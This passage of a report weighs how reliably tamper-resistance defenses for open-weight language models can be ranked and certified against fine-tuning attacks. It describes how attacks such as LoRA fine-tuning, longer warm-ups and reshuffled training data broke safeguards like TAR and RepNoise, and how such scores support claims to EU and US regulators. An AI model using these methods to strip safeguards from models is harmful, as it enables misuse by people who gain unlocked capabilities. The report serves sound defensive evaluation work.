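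Brugere and colleagues also crossed three training seeds with three attack seeds for three of the attacks, to separate variation between training runs from variation between attack runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, the composite scores of six defenses had a standard deviation between training runs of less than 0.07. AMRA's was about 0.34, more than the gap between second place and last. With fixed training settings, most of these defenses were therefore fairly repeatable, but a single AMRA checkpoint could have ranked almost anywhere below first place.

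A ranking of defenses against abliteration is almost no help in predicting which one best resists fine-tuning. In a side test on the smallest Llama model, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning left all seven defenses with harm scores between 0.705 and 0.790, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. LAT had the highest score after fine-tuning but the lowest, 0.004, against the worst abliteration attack. Of the 21 pairs of defenses, 13 change order between the two kinds of attack. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main study because it barely distinguished the defenses, and with gaps this small, the fine-tuning order may be mostly noise.

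### Does success under one attack predict success under another?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues studied this question with 65 checkpoints. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints during each run, and added a public TAR model. They then tried to recover biosecurity knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the weights or internal activations, three of them through fine-tuning.

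The result was a table showing how much each of 11 attacks raised WMDP accuracy on each of 65 checkpoints. Che's team analyzed it with principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be combined in different amounts to reproduce most of a table. They gave more weight to checkpoints that had forgotten the target knowledge while staying useful. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, so the 11 attacks overlap heavily in what they measure.

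That figure doesn't imply a stable ranking, because attacks that combine the three patterns in different proportions can put the checkpoints in quite different orders. If one pattern explained nearly everything, the order would be almost the same, or reversed, under every attack. The leading pattern separated two fine-tuning attacks, LoRA and full-weight training on biology papers, from the rest.

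Success under one prompt attack correlated strongly with success under another (0.78 to 0.97). Correlations among the tampering attacks were generally weaker and much more varied. In a clustering analysis, LoRA and full-weight fine-tuning were further apart than prompt attacks were from attacks on internal activations. An evaluator who replaced one prompt attack with another would probably get a similar ranking, but replacing LoRA with full-weight training is more likely to change it.

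Fine-tuning was more useful as an upper estimate of what prompt attacks can recover. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 checkpoints, and at least as much as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Evaluators can use fine-tuning to estimate how bad prompt attacks could get, but not which method resists them best. When each method is represented by its best checkpoint, 16 of the 28 pairs of methods change order between the strongest prompt attack and the strongest tampering attack, though many of the gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02.

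The 65 checkpoints also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all come from one base model and the eight from a single training run are stages of the same process. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoints aren't independent and don't use them for formal significance tests. Mixing early and late checkpoints may also inflate correlations, if many attacks recover little from the early ones because those models have barely forgotten anything.

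Agent benchmarks have a comparable problem when the scaffold changes. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, their estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across nine benchmarks. The lowest estimate had an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. It seems evaluators have to measure for each test whether the order holds when conditions change.

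### How many recipes a ranking needs

A D-study can turn the variance components into a number of recipes. Rearranging the formula for G gives

recipes needed = [target / (1 − target)] × (error variance with one recipe) / σ²(d)

For a target of 0.8, the first factor is 4. Chen and colleagues' comparison of five step sizes gave components of 0.0061 for defense, 0.0074 for step size and 0.0133 for interaction plus seed noise. A G of 0.8 therefore requires 4 × 0.0133 / 0.0061, or about 9 recipes. For Phi, the step-size component also counts as error, so reaching 0.8 requires 4 × 0.0207 / 0.0061, or about 14 recipes.

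We can also estimate how often pairs would swap. If scores follow a normal distribution, two tests of the same design with fresh recipes should have a tau of about (2/π) × arcsin(G). This gives the last column below:

| Recipes | G | Phi | Pairs expected to swap between two such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 26% |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 20% |
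| 14 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 17% |

Many researchers treat a reliability of 0.8 as good, but even then one pair of defenses in five would change order if another team repeated the test. Most of these would be pairs with similar scores, but at the top of a ranking those are often the pairs a developer cares about.

These numbers are more a worked example than a recommendation. The 95% interval for the single-recipe G runs from 0, where no number of recipes would be enough, to 0.96, where one would. The calculation also holds the optimizer, data, training length, base model and checkpoints fixed. Varying them could add more interaction and require more recipes.

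### Comparing one pair directly

In practice, evaluators often want to compare two defenses. Because both face the same recipes, evaluators can subtract one defense's score from the other's under each recipe and analyze the differences. Subtracting removes any shift that affects both scores equally.

For NPO minus FRP, the differences at the five step sizes are 0.009, 0.017, 0.081, 0.063 and 0.005. Their mean is 0.035 and their standard deviation is 0.035, so

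standard error = 0.035 / √5 ≈ 0.015

With only five differences, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.008 to 0.078. It includes zero, so the result is inconclusive even though FRP led every time. Counting wins is also inconclusive, because if the two defenses were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons about 6% of the time.

If further recipes gave a similar mean and spread, seven in total would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. A new study would need about ten recipes for an 80% chance of a clear answer. These estimates treat the step sizes as a random sample, but Chen and colleagues picked them from a grid that includes one very weak setting and one destructive one.

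The pooled variance components would have been misleading here. With five recipes, they imply a minimum detectable difference (the statistic Anand recommends) of 0.14, which is four times the gap between NPO and FRP. Most of that error comes from RMU, whose scores respond to step size very differently from NPO's and FRP's, so each pair of defenses needs its own standard error. RMU's average is 0.18 higher than FRP's, a much larger gap, but the difference varies so much between recipes that the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.43.

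### A design that could settle the question

A study could measure all of this in one crossed design:

- **Defenses:** eight methods that make the same kind of claim, such as unlearning a given subject, all applied to the same base model.
- **Checkpoints:** three per defense, trained with different seeds and the published settings.
- **Recipes:** 14, drawn at random from a range that the evaluators publish beforehand. The range covers step size, optimizer, schedule, kind of data, length and which weights the attacker trains.
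- **Seeds:** two new attack runs for every combination of checkpoint and recipe.

This comes to 8 × 3 × 14 × 2 = 672 attacks, a tenth of the number in TamperBench's searches. Repeating the study on a second base model would double the total. The extra attacks would be worth running to support a general claim about the methods, since model size alone changed which defense did best in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

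Before attacking any defense, the evaluators would try each recipe on an unlearned model outside the comparison. They would keep a recipe only if it recovered a set amount of what had been unlearned and left the model's utility largely intact, and they would draw replacements until 14 passed. The step-size range would need to differ by optimizer and kind of data. A recipe that passed would stay in the study even if every defense resisted it. If it ruined a defended model, the evaluators would record that model's score from before the attack.

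For ranking methods, the error variance of a defense's average is

σ²(c)/n_c + σ²(dr)/n_r + σ²(cr)/(n_c n_r) + σ²(s)/(n_c n_r n_s)

where c stands for checkpoints within a defense and cr for their interaction with recipes. The seed term has a divisor of 84, so an evaluator short of compute could drop the second seed with little loss of precision. The cost would be losing the separate estimate of seed noise. Extra recipes don't reduce the checkpoint term at all. If the pilot results show a defense as erratic as AMRA, more checkpoints of that defense would help much more than anything else.

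Every estimate needs an interval. If the single-recipe G were 0.31 again, testing eight defenses against 14 recipes would narrow its 95% interval from 0–0.96 to roughly 0.13–0.68, before allowing for differences between checkpoints. The interval would still be wide because eight defenses are a small sample. The paired comparisons would be more informative, but there are 28 of them, so about 1.4 would look significant by chance at the 5% level if all the defenses were equal. The analysis should correct for this. The evaluators should also report the range of ranks each defense could plausibly hold. Hardy and colleagues did so for AI models and found wide ranges even with about 30,000 runs, with the order of many neighboring models close to a coin toss.

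The last choice is the scale. Scores between 0 and 1 bunch up near the ends, where even a large difference in resistance can change them only slightly. Log odds spread them out:

log odds = ln[score / (1 − score)]

A rise from 0.02 to 0.07 is 1.3 on the log-odds scale, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is only 0.2. Converting scores to log odds never changes the order of defenses under a single recipe, but it can change the order of their averages across recipes because it gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log odds. For harm scores based on separate verdicts, evaluators can avoid this problem by modeling each answer as safe or unsafe, much as Hardy and colleagues modeled each task as solved or not. Extraction strength is a graded score, so it would need a model designed for proportions.

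For NPO and FRP, switching to log odds changes the 95% interval from [−0.008, 0.078] to [−0.002, 0.451], which only just includes zero. A slightly different data set could have given a significant result on one scale but not the other, so evaluators should choose the scale before seeing any scores.

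## What the scores can support in claims to regulators

A developer of an open-weight model may have to convince a regulator or an auditor that a safeguard will survive fine-tuning. Whether a tamper-resistance score helps depends on the developer's exact claim. The same scores may be good evidence that defense A resists fine-tuning better than defense B but almost no evidence that A is hard to break.

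### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law, places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to show that they meet these obligations. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with such models. Most models in tamper-resistance research have 1 to 8 billion parameters and are almost certainly too small to fall into this category.

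CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, and adhering to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission began enforcement, such as requesting information or access to a model, on August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

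Two provisions name fine-tuning attacks. Measure 5.1 requires signatories' safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The robustness required depends partly on how the company releases the model. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under the same kinds of pressure. The breadth and depth of testing should match how far the company relies on a safeguard when it judges the risk acceptable. A company whose whole case rests on a safeguard therefore can't test it as lightly as one whose model would be harmless without it.

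Neither provision sets a pass mark or a minimum number of recipes or seeds. Companies have to decide what "sufficiently robust" means and justify their answer. Several other commitments affect how they would test it:

| Part of the Code | What signatories commit to | What it means for fine-tuning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.1 | A safety margin that allows for weak testing and for safeguards that fail | A score just under the limit is not enough |
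| Appendix 3.1 | Evaluations that are valid and reproducible | Another team should be able to repeat the attacks |
| Appendix 3.2 | Eliciting at least as much from the model as the relevant misusers could | The search for strong recipes has to be as good as theirs |
| Appendix 3.4 | Enough computing power for long runs and re-runs | Cost is a poor excuse for using a single seed |
| Appendix 3.5 | Qualified external evaluators, with some exceptions | Someone other than the developer runs attacks too |

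The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. RepNoise's original test had no randomness, so it would meet that definition, even though shuffling the training examples produced much more successful attacks. The glossary also gives re-running evaluations "multiple times under different conditions" as an example of how to show that results are valid. This is much closer to a G-study, but a signatory could choose another method.

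### Auditors under the White House accord

In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the commitments are voluntary. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration had announced no enforcement mechanism; "morally binding" is the president's phrase.

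The companies have since agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

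None of these five items names a particular test. Companies and their auditors could include fine-tuning attacks in the standards, and companies that publish open-weight models have good reason to, but the list doesn't require it.

### "This safeguard can be removed"

A single successful fine-tuning attack, if verified, is enough to refute a general claim that a model's safeguards are durable. Refuting it doesn't require a G coefficient or a representative sample of recipes.

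Verification takes most of the effort. Evaluators should score the attacked model again with fresh answers, confirm that it still performs ordinary tasks, and repeat the attack. If the safeguard removed knowledge, they should also attack a model that never had it, to check that the attack isn't just reteaching the subject.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong the evidence from such a success is. If a test wrongly reports a success with probability ε, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that a model can produce a given harmful output by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. A test with no successes hardly changes these odds when successes are rare, because a model that can produce the output would probably have passed too.

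One successful attack doesn't show how often the method works or how much skill it takes. A regulator would need to know both to decide whether a safeguard is worth having.

### "A resists better than B"

This claim requires the ranking to stay the same across a declared universe of recipes. Evidence for this should include paired differences and rank statistics as well as a high G.

The two scores also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. That comparison would not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have this flaw. Their paper covers attacks through prompts and leaves out fine-tuning,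 but the same mistake is easy to make with fine-tuning attacks, for example by comparing NPO's score after one epoch with FRP's after five, or the average of three runs with the best of forty.

Developers may need to compare defenses even if they don't care about leaderboards. Under the EU Code, a signatory can skip some steps, including external evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. Among other conditions, the company must know of no difference in safety mitigations that could materially increase the risk, and it must allow for measurement error. A company that replaces one defense with another would therefore want to show that the new one is no worse.

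A claim that one defense is "no worse" than another can be easier to support than a claim that it is "better". In the step-size comparison by Chen and colleagues, the 95% interval for NPO's score minus FRP's runs from −0.008 to 0.078. This suggests that FRP's average extraction strength is at most about 0.008 higher than NPO's, so replacing NPO with FRP would reduce resistance very little. The interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that FRP is better. A company replacing FRP with NPO couldn't claim that NPO is no worse, because NPO's average could be 0.078 higher. These conclusions apply only to that range of step sizes and to one checkpoint of each defense.

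### "The score stays below X"

Signatories of the EU Code usually define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, so a developer may want to claim that a model stays below a tier even after someone fine-tunes it. For this claim, a recipe that raises every defense's score is a source of error, so Phi is the relevant coefficient. The score must also be below the limit by some margin to allow for this error.

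The invented variance components from earlier, with 100 for recipe, 60 for the interaction and 30 for seed, show how large that margin might be. They add up to 190. For one defense tested with n random recipes and one seed each, the margins for 95% confidence are

margin for the average over all recipes = 1.645 × √(190/n)

margin for one new attack = 1.645 × √(190 + 190/n)

The second is larger because a new attack brings its own variation. If the limit is 35%, the highest average score that would support each claim is:

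| Recipes tested | "The average is below 35%" | "A new random attack will score below 35%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 9% |
| 14 | 29% | 12% |

Testing more recipes brings the first figure closer to 35%, but the second can't rise much above 12%, because more testing doesn't make future attacks less varied. A developer who observes an average of 25% over 14 recipes can reasonably say that the average is below 35%, but the data don't support telling a regulator that the next attack will score below 35%.

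These figures assume normally distributed scores and known variance components. A real study has to estimate those components from a few defenses, so its margins should be wider. Neither column covers an attacker who searches for the strongest recipe.

### "No attacker within budget Y succeeds"

Regulators probably care most about the claim that no attacker within a given budget can undo a model's safeguards, and this claim is the hardest to support. It requires a strong search over everything an attacker could do within that budget, and even that would not prove it.

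A failed attack is evidence of resistance only if it would probably have worked on a model that doesn't resist. Kaur makes this precise for adaptive as well as fixed tests. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the safeguard is weak, and q₀ the chance if it is strong. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the safeguard is strong by

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

If an attack breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds that a safeguard is strong by 9. If the attack breaks only 5% of weak safeguards and 1% of strong ones, a failure multiplies those odds by 1.04, and it would take about 53 independent failures to provide as much evidence as one failure of the first attack. An attack that works equally often on weak and strong safeguards provides no evidence when it fails. The number of attacks in a filing therefore means little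 unless the developer also shows how those attacks perform on other models. Repeated runs of one recipe are not independent, so they provide less evidence than this calculation suggests.

A developer can honestly tell regulators only how hard it searched for attacks and what it found, because even a good search can miss the best attack. If the evaluators and the attacker draw recipes from the same range, the evaluators need 19 times as many runs as the attacker to keep the attacker's chance of finding a stronger attack at 5%. An attacker can also go outside that range, for instance by using an optimizer invented after the tests.

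### TAR and 5,000 steps

A published claim about TAR shows why these distinctions matter. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resists fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Researchers made this claim, but a company could easily make the same one in a regulatory filing.

The LoRA attacks in the original paper and the reruns by Qi and colleagues both show that an attacker can remove the safeguard.

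There is decent evidence that TAR resists tampering better than no defense on average, but so few of the 28 attacks used LoRA that we can conclude little about attackers who prefer it.

Whether the score stays below a limit depends on which score the developer uses. If the limit were 35%, the published average of 31.3% would pass, but the most successful reruns would far exceed it. A developer could report the average truthfully and still mislead a regulator who took it as the maximum.

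The sentence is false as a claim about every attacker with 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues designed an attack with a longer warm-up that broke the defense in only 1,000 steps. This was a fair test because they deliberately stayed within the threat model that TAR's developers described. The developers tried attacks of 5,000 steps, but that figure doesn't measure the effort needed to break the defense, because a shorter attack with better settings can do more.

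The evidence supports a less impressive claim: "In 28 listed attacks of up to 5,000 steps, average accuracy was 31.3%, compared with 70.5% without the defense. Attacks using LoRA largely removed the safeguard. We did not test longer warm-ups."

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and they warned that larger step sizes could break the defense. Regulators need this kind of warning, but it wasn't enough here, because attacks within the tested range of step sizes could succeed when Qi and colleagues changed only the order of the examples.

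### What a safe's rating gets right

The TL-15 rating for safes is a good model for a bounded claim. It specifies an expert burglar, common tools and 15 minutes, and people don't take it to mean that the safe can never be opened.

An equivalent claim for a model might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We ran 200 recipes drawn at random from the attached range, each for at most 1,000 steps with at most 5,000 documents. No attack that preserved at least 90% of the model's utility raised its biosecurity score above 35%.

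The range of recipes corresponds to the tools, and the steps and documents correspond to the minutes. A reader can also use the claim to calculate the remaining uncertainty. If none of n attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the share of recipes in the range that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 1.5% for 200 attacks. If the true share were 1.5%, an attacker who tried 50 random recipes would have a 53% chance of at least one success.

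The comparison with safes has limits. A safe's fifteen-minute rating is useful partly because an alarm may bring someone before the time is up, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model. The attacker can also try as many times as they like, starting each time from an undamaged copy. After one success, they can share the unlocked model with people who have no skill. A model's rating should therefore cover many attempts.

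The claim should also specify that the scores are for fine-tuning attacks, because they don't cover methods that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle against such methods.

### A standard recipe or an adaptive attacker

A regulator could publish a fixed set of recipes and ask every developer to use it. The scores would be comparable between companies and from year to year, and an auditor could check them by rerunning the attacks. Recipe effects would cancel in any ranking because every defense would face the same recipes.

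The drawback of a published test is that developers can train against it, as TAR's developers did with one of their own attacks. This isn't necessarily cheating, but a good score on a recipe that shaped the defense is much weaker evidence that the defense resists other recipes. Booster's very different results against weak and strong attacks show how misleading such a score can be.

Adaptive testers study the defense, then design an attack for it. Qi and colleagues did this with TAR when they noticed the early jump in the loss and changed the schedule to remove it. One run of a test like this can reveal more than a long list of unsuitable recipes, but it is harder to repeat because the result depends on the testers' skill and time. If one team tests defense A and a better team tests defense B, B may look weaker for that reason alone.

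The EU Code calls for reproducible results and for tests that match the abilities of real misusers. Reproducibility is easiest to achieve with a fixed set of fine-tuning recipes, but matching real misusers calls for adaptive testing.

As a compromise, an auditor could draw recipes at random from a published range after the developer has handed over the final checkpoint. The developer could still prepare for the whole range, which is what a regulator should want, but couldn't tune the defense to the particular recipes drawn. For rankings, every company's model should be tested on the same recipes. This matters under the White House accord because each of the six companies is to hire its own auditor. With the invented components, the reliability of a ranking would be 0.67 if all the auditors used the same three recipes, but 0.49 if each auditor drew three separately.

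Evaluators can then run adaptive attacks, with the same time limit for every defense. They should report those results separately, because averaging them with the results from the random recipes would hide what a skilled attacker can do.

### What a filing should disclose

Under Measure 7.3 of the EU Code, signatories already have to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with how they ran and scored the tests. For fine-tuning attacks, a useful filing would include:

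- **The universe of recipes:** the optimizers, step sizes, schedules, data, lengths and trained weights that the claim covers, how the evaluators chose recipes from that range, and which recipes the developer used to build the defense.
- **Seeds:** the number of attack seeds and defended checkpoints, with the score of every run.
- **Search effort:** the number of trials per defense, the search method, the computing time, and the best score after different numbers of trials.
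- **The utility limit:** how much damage an attack may do before it no longer counts, the tests that measure the damage, and how many attacks the limit excluded.
- **Intervals:** the uncertainty in each average, difference and reliability coefficient, with the sources of variation that the interval covers.
- **Failed attacks:** their scores, and evidence that the same recipes work on a model without the defense.

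Utility has to be measured with several tests because a single test can miss serious damage. Qi and colleagues tested the second public version of TAR before any attack. It scored 55.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.7% for the original model. Accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems fell much further, from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model also often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and it complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original did. The EU Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would probably have exposed the nonsense answers.

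A company can make a full disclosure to a regulator without publishing a working attack. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that signatories send to the EU's AI Office. A company could give the regulator the exact recipes and publish the range, the number of attempts and the distribution of scores.

Signatories also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one obvious condition is that someone finds a better fine-tuning recipe. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so it should say before release which result from an outside tester would refute its claim.
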